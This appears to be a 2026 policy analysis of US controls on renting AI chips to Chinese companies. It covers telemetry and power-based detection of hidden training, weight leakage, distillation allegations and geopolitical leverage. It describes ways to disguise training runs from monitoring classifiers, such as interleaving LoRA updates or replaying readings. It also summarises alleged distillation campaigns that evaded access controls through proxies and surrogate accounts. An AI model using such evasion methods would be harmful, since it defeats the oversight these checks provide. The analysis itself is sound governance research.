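The November rule requires chip suppliers to collect customer checks that could give BIS some of the information it would need, but the rule does not appear to have anyone routinely add up small rentals across operators. Even a complete total of rented compute would leave out chips that Chinese companies own. Scripps News cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips reached China illegally in 2025.

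Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that providers could detect split training runs. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that this requires each provider to recognize training on its own chips. A customer who can disguise training can defeat the scheme.

### What a provider can infer without reading the work

The number of chips and the length of the rental limit how much computing a customer can do, as in the earlier example of a 5,000-chip rental. Network traffic can show whether the customer is training a model. Ansari notes that providers also record power draw, which gives further clues.

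A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Sometimes many of the chips pause together, and the facility's power draw can fall to 20 to 25 percent of its maximum within seconds and recover just as quickly. When a finished model serves users, power use varies less predictably because it depends on their requests.

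Training and serving differ physically because they involve different steps. Serving takes only a forward pass, in which data moves through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an update that changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. The speed of the update depends mainly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. A power meter can detect this repeated dip without access to the weights or the data.

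### How well the methods work

Earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only when nobody was trying to hide it. In April 2026 Ansari found no systematic tests against deliberate disguise. Two studies have since tested classifiers against it.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from laptop processors to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 ran finished models and 185 did other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they read nine standard measurements from each chip, including power, temperature and memory use. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training runs and retraining their classifier to detect the disguised runs. Almost half of the training runs in the data were disguised.

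In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their data included 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, and they tested four ways of disguising a workload.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
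|---|---|---|
| Source of the readings | The chip's own reports | A separate sensor on the power cables |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% (training or not) | 97% (training, running a model, or other work) |
| Detection of the hardest disguise when new to the classifier | 43% | 48–88%; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Largest setup | 8 chips | 1 chip |

In both studies, the hardest disguise to detect involved low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones. The customer mixes short LoRA updates with long stretches of ordinary use, so most of the recording looks like a model serving the public. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate by adding a rule based on the dip in power during an update. Because they designed the rule for this disguise, its success is weaker evidence of how well they would detect one they had not anticipated.

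Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A well-funded army might accept the delay, but it would need more chip-hours, which would appear on its bill. LoRA is also limited to adapting an existing model.

False alarms could be a bigger problem for a provider than missed cases. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of runs that were not training. Suppose a provider had 10,000 non-training jobs and 100 undeclared training jobs. At the same error rates, it would flag about 306 non-training jobs and 99 training jobs, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Watching each job for longer could reduce the errors. The provider could also require more evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then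 miss more training.

Neither study tested a system close to the size of a rented cluster. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of the training they ran on several chips at once, but a customer with thousands of chips has more ways to divide and disguise its work. For whole data centers, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes searching the facility's power draw for the regular rhythm of training. It tests the method on simulated power data that includes smaller background jobs, so it still needs testing on a real facility.

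To apply the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, an operator has to make a finer distinction, between kinds of finished model. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a method called WAVE can distinguish types of finished model with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but it makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. For now, an operator would have to rely largely on what the customer tells it.

### Why civilian and military work look alike

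None of these methods can distinguish civilian from military use. Suppose two customers adapt the same language model, one with hospital records and the other with battlefield reports. If they use the same program and settings and similar amounts of text, their chips perform the same kinds of calculation on different numbers. The two jobs take about the same amount of time, power and network traffic. Rahman and Tajdari chose readings that reveal nothing about the training data or the weights. This protects customers' privacy, but it also excludes the information that would distinguish the two uses.

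The two customers might even want the same model. A model that translates documents or finds flaws in software is useful to both a company and an intelligence agency. A customer may not decide who will get the model until the rental is over. Once the customer has downloaded the weights, it can pass on a copy without the provider noticing. Proof that the customer trained on an approved dataset would not prevent this.

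More intrusive measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered parts of a model's design from its chip's physical emissions, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided its work internally. A provider that used these methods would in effect be reading the customer's work, and it could still find the purpose hard to judge, because a question about moving fuel by truck could come from a mining company or an armored division.

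In practice, a provider has to judge the purpose mostly from the customer's identity. Evidence that an unknown company is running a large training job can justify asking more questions. If the company is secretly working for the military, ownership records, contracts or an intelligence report are more likely to reveal this than the training job's power draw.

### Who controls the building

In a provider's own data center, the customer controls the programs it runs, while the provider controls the underlying software and the power supply. The customer can disguise its work but would have to break into the provider's systems to falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's method suits this arrangement because it adds almost no overhead and needs no new hardware.

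A customer with the chips in its own building controls the software that reports the readings. The customer could invent readings, or replay those from a permitted job while running another. Gargiulo and Kulp note that no improvement to the classifier can detect this if the customer will accept some loss of speed. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future hardware will prevent the customer from turning off or falsifying the readings. A separate sensor would not depend on the customer's software, but an inspector would need access to the building and probably a permanent presence there. China would find that hard to accept, given its objections to American surveillance.

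Attestation could protect the readings if the owner could not tamper with the device that signs them. But researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated attestation on current systems. Intel and AMD, whose processors run many AI servers, replied that their protections are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

That reply is reasonable for an ordinary cloud service, where the provider guards the building and the customer never touches the machine. But if a supplier put attesting chips in an excluded state, the party it needed to check would control the building. Inspectors could look for signs of tampering, but might find them only after the owner had used the chips for a forbidden project. Until the hardware improves, the supplier should treat a signed report from such a chip as useful evidence that still needs an independent check.

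Foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies fall between the two cases. The customer does not control the hardware, but neither does the US government or the chip supplier, and the operator may have reasons to protect a large customer. In Rahman and Tajdari's cloud scenario, the operator wants to find hidden training. If the operator were willing to help the customer hide it, the readings would be no more reliable than those from a customer's own building. BIS could address this by requiring a separately owned power meter and short-notice inspections in its licenses. An operator in Malaysia might accept these terms more readily than a company in China.

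## Which secrets leak, and to whom

A provider that knows who its customer is must still consider what that customer can take away. Critics of both sales and rental warn that secrets will leak, but they often mean different things. A tenant, the company renting the compute, can leave with the weights of a model it trained there, and its engineers can learn how to use large clusters. The tenant's own secrets can also leak to the provider and the provider's government. Some remedies for one of these problems make another worse.

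### Weights that leave with the tenant

A trained model is a small file compared with the computing that went into it. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a link that carries 10 gigabits a second moves it in:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

| What the tenant copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
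|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, two bytes per parameter | 0.81 terabytes | 11 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| A trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| A trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| A trillion parameters with everything needed to resume training | About 14 terabytes | 3 hours | 31 hours |

The last row includes extra numbers that a training program keeps for each parameter, bringing the total to about 14 bytes per parameter in a common setup. A tenant needs these numbers to continue an unfinished run smoothly on other machines, but can use the model without them.

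A provider can stop a tenant's computing on the day it learns of a problem, but it can't take back a model the tenant has already copied. A tenant that copies its model every night loses at most a day of training when it is cut off. The tenant then needs other chips to run the model, but far fewer than it used for training. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the one-terabyte model. Several large Chinese internet companies had reportedly obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November 2026, enough for each company to hold more than 1,000 copies.

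RAND's case for renting is therefore weaker for training than for running models. A company that rents chips to run a chatbot needs them for every answer, so the chatbot stops when the provider ends the contract, unless the company has other chips. A company that rents chips to train a model needs them only until the model is finished. The provider can still prevent the next model by cutting the company off, and the old model loses value as competitors improve, but it keeps the abilities it already has, such as finding flaws in software.

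If the tenant publishes the weights, even its own government can't take them back. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026, and Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release brought a year of policy arguments to a head. The White House has said that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in Thailand, but this does not show how much the chips contributed to K3.

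### What a tenant learns

Training a model on thousands of chips takes practical skill. Engineers have to divide the model among the chips, keep the chips from waiting for one another and restart quickly after failures. A tenant's engineers might learn some of this from the provider's support staff or from software the provider has tuned for its cluster, and they would also learn by doing the work.

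No published study appears to measure how much tenants learn this way. Indirect evidence suggests that experienced Chinese developers learn little from renting. DeepSeek trained V3 in China on chips it already had, and published an account of its methods. Model designs are often public too, as BIS noted in 2025. A company that had never trained a large model would have more to learn.

Rental could matter more for new hardware. A Chinese company can't legally buy Blackwell chips, so renting is its only lawful way to practice on them. Much of what it learned about tuning software for those chips would not carry over to Huawei's. A company that bought the chips would learn more, because it would also have to power, cool, connect and repair them.

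BIS already treats sending controlled software or nonpublic manuals to a tenant as an export. A license could go further and limit support to public documentation, but it could not stop the tenant's engineers from learning through practice.

The same knowledge also spreads through publications and hiring. Meta's published account of training Llama 3.1 405B describes 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, and explains how its engineers kept the run going. Developers of leading closed models publish much less. Hiring can fill some of the gap, since engineers who have run a large cluster take that experience to their next employer, and chip licenses do not control who changes jobs.

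### Distillation and the allegations of 2026

Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability without access to its weights. A developer sends questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers commonly use it to make smaller models that cost less to run, but Chinese companies have allegedly used it on American models without permission.

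In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models through distillation, according to *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic made a similar accusation that month against DeepSeek and two other companies. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that foreign groups based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to avoid detection. He also warned that distillation lets a developer remove the original model's safeguards. The Chinese embassy replied that China respected intellectual property and owed its progress to its own effort and international cooperation.

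In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. DeepSeek allegedly used the results to train V3 and its reasoning model, R1.

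According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that hid information about the user. They also used proxies called "transfer stations" to get around geographic limits, and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. When one route was blocked, software switched to another. Some requests were meant to extract the model's written reasoning as well as its final answers, which gives the model trained on them worked solutions to learn from.

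China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless on September 9 (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The Associated Press noted in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) that the exchange came shortly before planned talks between Trump and Xi. Defending the technique does not answer the narrower allegation that companies disguised themselves to get around access limits.

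The agencies also claimed that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". This is hard to accept in terms of quantity of text, because even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. The claim is more plausible for particular abilities, because a fairly small set of worked solutions can improve the reasoning of a model that already handles language well.

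Distillation also takes little compute. Training a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens requires about:

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ operations

At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would finish in about two hours. The November rule's threshold therefore limits how quickly a tenant can train a large model from scratch, but hardly affects the tenant's ability to learn from someone else's model. Even a complete ban on rental would leave the accounts and proxies in place. A cloud provider that sells access to both chips and American models could at least compare the two customer lists.

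### What the host can see

Renting also exposes the tenant. The host owns the machines and, without special protection, can read their memory and disks, so it could copy the tenant's training data, code or an unreleased model. The danger is smaller for models the tenant plans to publish anyway, as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do, but even these companies may want to hide their data and failed experiments. Much of this would also interest American intelligence agencies. In a third country, the operator's staff and the local government might have access too.

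Confidential computing would protect the tenant by making it the verifier of the host's hardware. The tenant encrypts its data before uploading it. Once it has accepted an attestation report from the hardware, it sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the protected area. The processor decrypts the data there and encrypts anything that leaves. The host still controls the electricity and the network, but it can read only encrypted data.

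This protection has gaps for a Chinese developer. It does not yet work across many chips, so it cannot cover most large training runs. In a rented data center, the host also has the physical access that researchers have used to defeat attestation. Even when renting from a Malaysian operator, the developer has to trust Nvidia and either Intel or AMD, the American companies whose keys are used to authenticate the hardware.

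### Confidentiality against monitoring

If the protection works, the host cannot read the workload it is supposed to check. The host can still count chip-hours and measure power, but it cannot search the data or the model for signs of military work. It also cannot tell whether an encrypted one-terabyte transfer contains weights or a routine backup.

Attestation could ease this conflict by revealing selected facts, such as the amount of computing, and keeping the rest private. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside evaluator could also test a model without receiving its weights. The evaluator would send the test into the protected area, and only the result would come out.

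They also suggest encrypting the connections between chips to protect weights and data as they move through the cluster. The same system could show how many chips were working together. It would then serve both the host, which needs to know the size of the cluster, and the tenant, which needs to hide what passes through it.

A supplier that still worried about military use could ask to read the work itself, but few Chinese companies with valuable secrets would accept that.

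O'Gara and colleagues think reliable monitoring could reduce the need to keep chips out of rival countries, though governments might first require extremely high confidence in it. They also warn that governments could use the monitoring for surveillance. Their proposal would need secure hardware and limits on who receives the reports and what recipients may do with them.

### Renting only for running models

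A supplier could avoid much of the weight problem by renting chips only for running finished models. The tenant would upload a model it already had, and its users would receive answers. The tenant would leave with nothing new except those answers and the service's records.

BIS wrote a related distinction into the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. The rule let BIS approve certain data center companies in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the conditions, an approved company needed permission to train the most advanced controlled models for customers based outside a short list of countries, but it could adapt such a model for them if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations. This condition did not prohibit renting out chips to run models or selling access to a model over a network. BIS removed the approval program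 in November 2026.

A host would still have to recognize training that the tenant disguised as ordinary use. Training and ordinary use are also hard to separate fully, because running a model can help train one. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training favors the attempts that succeed. A tenant could generate the attempts on rented chips and adjust the weights on its own chips. Ten billion tokens of output, at about four bytes each, take up 40 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in 32 seconds.

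A limit on training also doesn't prevent harm from running a model. BIS listed cyber-espionage and disinformation among its reasons for the November rule. A military service could use a rented cluster to analyze intelligence without training anything. A supplier that allowed customers only to run models could still interrupt that work, but it would first have to discover it.

### Sealing the weights inside the data center

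Alternatively, the tenant could train a model without ever receiving the weights. The hardware would encrypt them with a key that works only inside the approved data center, and the tenant and its users would reach the model over a network. The main advantage of renting is that the supplier can withdraw access, and this would then apply to the trained model as well as the chips.

The protection depends on who controls the key. A host that can use it alone can copy the tenant's model, while a tenant that can use it alone can move the weights to its own country. Requiring both to approve any transfer would protect each from the other, but the host could still withhold the model by refusing. That would be a large risk for a company that had spent $54 million on a training run, the price in the earlier example of 5,000 H100s. Sealing also makes no sense for a developer that intends to publish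 its weights.

The host would also have to limit outgoing traffic so that the tenant could not smuggle the weights out among ordinary answers. This limit works much better for small services than for large ones. If a service produced 10,000 tokens a second, or about 40 kilobytes, a tenant that replaced every answer with pieces of the model would need more than nine months to send out a terabyte. At a million tokens a second, it would need only about three days.

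The tenant can also get around the seal through distillation, by asking its own model as many questions as it likes and training a second model at home on the answers. The copy would probably be weaker, and the tenant would need its own chips to train it. But if the US agencies are right, Chinese companies have already copied valuable abilities from American models whose weights they never held, and a tenant would find this easier with a model it was allowed to use freely.

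### The weights control of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule tried to control the file by law. It created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS wanted developers to keep the weights of the most advanced American models outside the United States only under strict security. The rule did not cover a model's design or supporting code as such, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. It had three main exceptions:

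- weights that the developer had published
- closed models that other developers had built on published ones, if the additional training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher
- closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model

Because of the last exception, the control would have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a larger open one. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no model met the criteria, but it expected the most advanced ones to meet them soon.

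The control also applied to weights that companies trained abroad on certain American-controlled chips. A Chinese tenant that trained a large closed model in Malaysia would have needed a US license to send its own weights to Beijing, and BIS would have presumed against granting it. A cluster the size of Tencent's 15,000 B200s would need about four months to train such a model with 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ operations or published the weights, the control would not have applied. DeepSeek V3 was trained with about one-thirtieth of the threshold number of operations.

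Enforcement would have been difficult because nobody inspects files leaving a data center the way customs officers inspect servers, and an encrypted transfer can take only minutes. The law might still have deterred cloud companies and tenants with business in the United States, since BIS could punish them afterwards. It would have had less effect on a tenant that already expected to lose access.

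BIS removed the classification for model weights in November 2026, along with the provision that extended it to models trained abroad, as Holland & Knight explains. BIS still controls the hardware but no longer has a general control on models trained on it, although the January 2026 terms for selling H200s to China keep a condition on weights.

### Controls on access to American models

The Commerce Department can still restrict particular models. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order followed a report that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it switched the models off for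 everyone.

The department relied on its authority over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying that rule to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On June 30 the department withdrew the requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

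Reddie points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the weights of such models stay in the United States while companies sell their capabilities worldwide through the cloud. A control on access could therefore make distillation harder, though the proxies described in September would still help some users evade it. The control would do little about a Chinese tenant's own model, because that model has no American developer to receive the order.

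### Models trained for companies in excluded states

The November rule addresses that case through the chips. BIS says in its introduction to the rule that computing "for" a company from an excluded state can include work by a customer from elsewhere. Holland & Knight quote the passage, which covers a customer that trains a model for such a company, takes part in the training or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". WilmerHale warn that data centers will have to look more closely even at permitted customers.

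Suppose a Singaporean company rents 2,000 B200s in Thailand and trains a model for a Chinese bank. The chips have an aggregate TPP of 72 million, six times the threshold, so a supplier that knew about the plan would need a license to ship them, even if the bank never accessed the cluster.

The rule is less clear about models that a developer offers to everyone. "Providing" a model could mean handing over its weights or just letting people query it over a network. A European company that trains an open model in Thailand makes it available to everyone, including Chinese companies, so a broad reading of the passage could cover that company's cluster. When BIS revises the rule, it could clarify whether it meant to include general publication.

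A later sale creates another gap. The Singaporean company might train the model for its own use, end the rental and sell the weights to the Chinese bank a year later. The supplier would not have known about the sale when it shipped the chips, and the data center would no longer be providing computing. Without the old classification, selling the weights themselves would apparently need no license unless another restriction applied, such as those on military uses. BIS could require reports of who receives the weights as a condition of a rental license, but it would have to decide how long that duty lasts after the rental ends.

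## Does conditional access create lasting leverage?

Once a rental has ended, a supplier can influence the customer only if the customer wants to rent again. Supporters of conditional access expect that access that can be withdrawn will keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, and that Washington can use this dependence for years. Critics think the threat of withdrawal makes China build its own chips sooner and stop renting American ones once it can.

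If supporters are right, Chinese companies should put off buying domestic chips while American ones are available, and should make concessions to keep their access. If critics are right, domestic chips should gain market share after each American restriction and keep it when the restriction is eased. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025), Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, asked how dependent Chinese companies were willing to become and whether the United States could use their dependence later.

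### How much China still depends on American chips

The market research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, or 34 percent, and Huawei 572,000, or 28 percent. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 percent, and three other Chinese makers had between 3 and 5 percent each. Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent in a year, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000.

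These figures fit the critics' prediction. Nvidia kept losing ground even after Washington allowed H20 sales again and approved the H200. But Beijing was also limiting imports of American chips, so the figures do not show what Chinese companies would have bought without either government's restrictions.

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power. The H20 has about a fifth of the processing power of Huawei's 910C, though it has more memory bandwidth. If the Nvidia chips that disappeared from the market were mostly H20s, China may have gained more processing power than the counts suggest. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled chips.

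According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claims that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, although the company admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. IDC's figures show Nvidia ahead. Huawei may have overtaken Nvidia since June, or Xu and IDC may be counting different things.

Huawei's output has grown faster than some analysts expected. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) put its production at 805,000 chips in 2025. It also cited forecasts that production would fall in 2026 unless Huawei could import more high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and that US rules keep from China. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped chips at an annual rate of more than 1.1 million. Huawei may have drawn on stock or found memory elsewhere, so this doesn't prove the shortage is over. Xu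 says Huawei still cannot meet demand within China and has no plans to expand abroad for now.

Chinese chips remain behind in quality. AI Frontiers reports that, under Huawei's own 2025 roadmap, the company would have no chip to match the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest. ServerNews gives a more recent schedule, with the Ascend 960 series arriving from early 2027. The Ascend 970, due in 2028, would have three times the memory bandwidth of an H200, which by then will have been on sale for about four years.

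Leverage depends most on the share of Chinese training done on domestic chips, which is poorly documented. AI Frontiers cites a count in which Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024. That count gives small experiments the same weight as leading models and predates much of Huawei's growth, but no later public count appears to exist. Shipments of AI chips other than graphics processors have since risen nearly 80 percent in a year, according to Baptista and Pan, but many of those chips are designed for particular tasks, such as running finished models. Tencent's warning that the November rule would probably delay its next models also suggests that training still depends heavily on American chips.

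A cut-off does the most lasting damage to companies that run finished models, but that is the work Chinese chips can take over most easily. China depends on American chips most for training, where the customer can keep the weights after a cut-off. Both points complicate the case for renting.

### Moving off Nvidia's software

CNAS researchers writing in Just Security accept that Nvidia's software creates some dependence. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades adding tools and ready-made code to its CUDA platform, and engineers who know it are reluctant to learn another. But the researchers call the cost of switching "surmountable". A company can run Chinese software on American chips first and change the chips later. DeepSeek has trained on American chips while adapting its models to run on Chinese ones, and Huawei is working on ways to make CUDA programs run on other hardware.

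More recent evidence supports this, though some of it comes from Huawei. According to ServerNews, Huawei's chip unit says software was the main obstacle for its chips, but that this has changed in the past 18 months. It credits new model designs, which led developers to rely less on CUDA-specific features. DeepSeek has also published tools to help other developers use Ascend chips. Each company that switches makes it easier for the next, so dependence on software could end faster than it built up.

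Sales therefore seem unlikely to keep Chinese developers loyal for long. Renting doesn't change this much, because a tenant on Nvidia chips writes the same CUDA programs as an owner. In one respect renting ties the customer less, since a tenant can leave when its contract ends, while a company that has bought 10,000 H200s has a reason to keep its CUDA code for as long as the chips last.

Renting creates a stronger dependence on supply, but the tenant knows this and can prepare. Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk in August 2025 that the large Chinese cloud companies were all buying some Ascend chips because they did not know when Washington might cut them off. They were responding to uncertain chip sales, and a tenant whose provider can shut it out in minutes has more reason to buy alternatives.

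In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) expect H200 imports to serve as a "temporary bridge" while China increases its own production. They report that Beijing has tied some approvals of foreign chips to purchases of domestic ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Under such a requirement, American sales could bring Huawei more orders.

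Their memo also warns that each added layer of monitoring can shorten how long American companies have influence, because customer checks worry China's security services and give them more reason to favor domestic computing. If so, a supplier that imposes heavy conditions gets more control over each rental but may have fewer years to use it. The memo also notes that owning chips can be cheaper than renting and less exposed to policy changes, so a government that sells H200s freely weakens the leverage it gets from renting out computing.

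### When a threat to withdraw compute is believable

A threat to cut off a customer works only if the customer thinks the supplier might do it and the customer would lose more from being cut off than from giving in, and both conditions depend on timing.

Take the earlier example of a company that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days. Suppose it also has a cluster in China that runs at a fraction *f* of the rented cluster's speed. If the provider cuts it off on day *t*, it can copy out its partly trained model and finish at home. The remaining work would have taken 90 − *t* days on the rented chips and takes (90 − *t*)/*f* days at home, so the delay is:

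(90 − *t*) × (1/*f* − 1) days

The table also gives the rent that the provider would lose, at $5 per chip-hour.

| Day of the cut-off | Delay if the home cluster is a quarter as fast | Delay if it is half as fast | Rent the provider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 days | 80 days | $48 million |
| 45 | 135 days | 45 days | $27 million |
| 80 | 30 days | 10 days | $6 million |
| 90 | None | None | None |

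These delays would be longer if the home cluster were in use or the company could not move its program there immediately. Switching from Nvidia chips to Huawei's would add weeks or more.

Suppose the provider demands a safety test that takes five days. On day 10, being cut off would delay a company with the slower home cluster by 240 days, so it should agree to the test if it sees at least a 1 in 48 chance of being cut off for refusing. On day 80, being cut off would delay a company with the faster home cluster by only 10 days, so it should agree only if the chance is at least 1 in 2. If the test took a month, that company would do better to refuse and finish at home.

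The supplier's position also changes during the run. The rent the provider would lose by cutting off access falls every day, and when chips are scarce it can soon find another tenant. The main risk to the US government, Chinese retaliation, does not fall in the same way. By day 80 a cut-off would barely delay the model but could still start a trade dispute, so a Chinese company could reasonably doubt that Washington would order one. The threat is more believable early in the run, but that is when the provider knows least about what the model will be able to do. Testing at fixed points from early in the run would help, because the supplier could make its first demand without waiting for evidence of danger.

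After the training run, a cut-off threatens only the company's next model and any service it still runs on rented chips. That may still matter a great deal to a company that plans to train again within months. As Chinese chips improve, *f* rises toward 1 and the delay caused by a cut-off approaches zero at every stage.

Long contracts also make the threat to cut off access less believable. A Malaysian operator that evicts a tenant years before the contract ends risks an empty building and perhaps a lawsuit. It will probably resist unless Washington threatens the operator's own chip supply, as it does under the rental rule of November 2026.

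### A lever that works once

Tan argues that the United States can restrict China's cloud access as a whole only once. If it does so too early, it gives up future leverage for a small immediate gain, because China would respond by speeding up its own chip production. But he also says that closing the cloud would make licenses Washington might offer for slightly older chips more valuable in negotiations, because Chinese companies have less need for those chips while they can rent the best ones abroad. The legal power to restrict the cloud could also be useful as a threat, even if the government doesn't use it.

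A government can cut off access more than once. Washington stopped H20 sales in 2025 and then restored them, so it could have stopped them again. But Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip after it returned, so a second cut-off would have hurt less. By contrast, a provider that cuts off a single company for working with the military can still threaten to cut off the others, and if it has kept to its stated rules, they have little new reason to leave.

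Suppose the United States imposed a general cut-off when China was renting a third of its computing power abroad, as the Institute for Progress had forecast for the end of 2027. If China lost all of that in a day, its remaining computing power would have to grow by half to make up the loss. That would take roughly seven months if it doubled every year, or a year if it grew by 50 percent annually. China would still be behind where it would otherwise have been, but the United States could not easily inflict the same loss again.

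The November rule uses only part of this leverage, because Chinese customers can still use data centers in the United States and BIS can license some rentals abroad. The first large test comes on February 17, 2027, the deadline for licensing existing services. Chinese chip orders over the following year should show how much the cut-off sped up the move to domestic hardware.

### What China can withhold in return

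China can answer with minerals. Tan writes that it controls 93 percent of the world's manufacturing of magnets, which American defense companies need. It has used this position several times:

- In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Observers saw this as retaliation for the Biden administration's latest chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).
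- In April 2025, after President Trump announced global tariffs, it imposed export controls on seven rare earths.
- In October 2025 it widened those controls. The United States had just extended its own export controls to subsidiaries that are majority-owned by restricted Chinese companies, though American tariffs also played a part.

Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce, and each side suspended its newest restrictions for a year. Tan counts the truce as a success for American leverage, because the Trump administration kept its access to rare earths partly by suspending the subsidiary rule. Supporters of conditional access could cite it as the kind of concession they predict, although each government mostly got back what the other had just taken away. The deal also concerned minerals and didn't require Chinese companies to develop AI differently. If Washington uses its control over compute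 to secure rare earths, it can't easily use that control to get safety tests from Chinese companies as well.

So far China hasn't restricted mineral exports in response to the November 2026 rule. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. This is evidence against the view that any restriction on compute will bring immediate retaliation.

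The extension, however, suspends the ban only until January 27, 2027. The pause on the wider rare-earth controls ends on January 10, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and so does the trade truce. Beijing can therefore decide whether to renew both suspensions before Chinese tenants face the February deadline. It also has milder options than a full ban. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told Voice of America that China's general licensing requirements and its prohibition on exports to US military users remain in force. American officials have complained that shipments of rare-earth magnets were smaller and slower than they expected even under the truce.

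American dependence on Chinese rare earths may shrink too. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports that Trump said on November 17 that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in 10 months. He gave no details in those remarks, and new mines and refineries usually take years. A threat to withdraw compute would become more believable if the United States found other suppliers before China could make enough good chips. If China caught up in chips first, the threat would be weaker and the United States would still need the magnets.

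### Supercomputers sold under supervision

From the 1970s to the 1990s, the United States let India, China and the Soviet Union buy some powerful American computers on similar terms, on condition that they did not use them for weapons work. US export regulations of the 1990s listed safeguards that officials could attach to a supercomputer license, including usage logs, limits on remote terminals, inspections, and on-site supplier staff.

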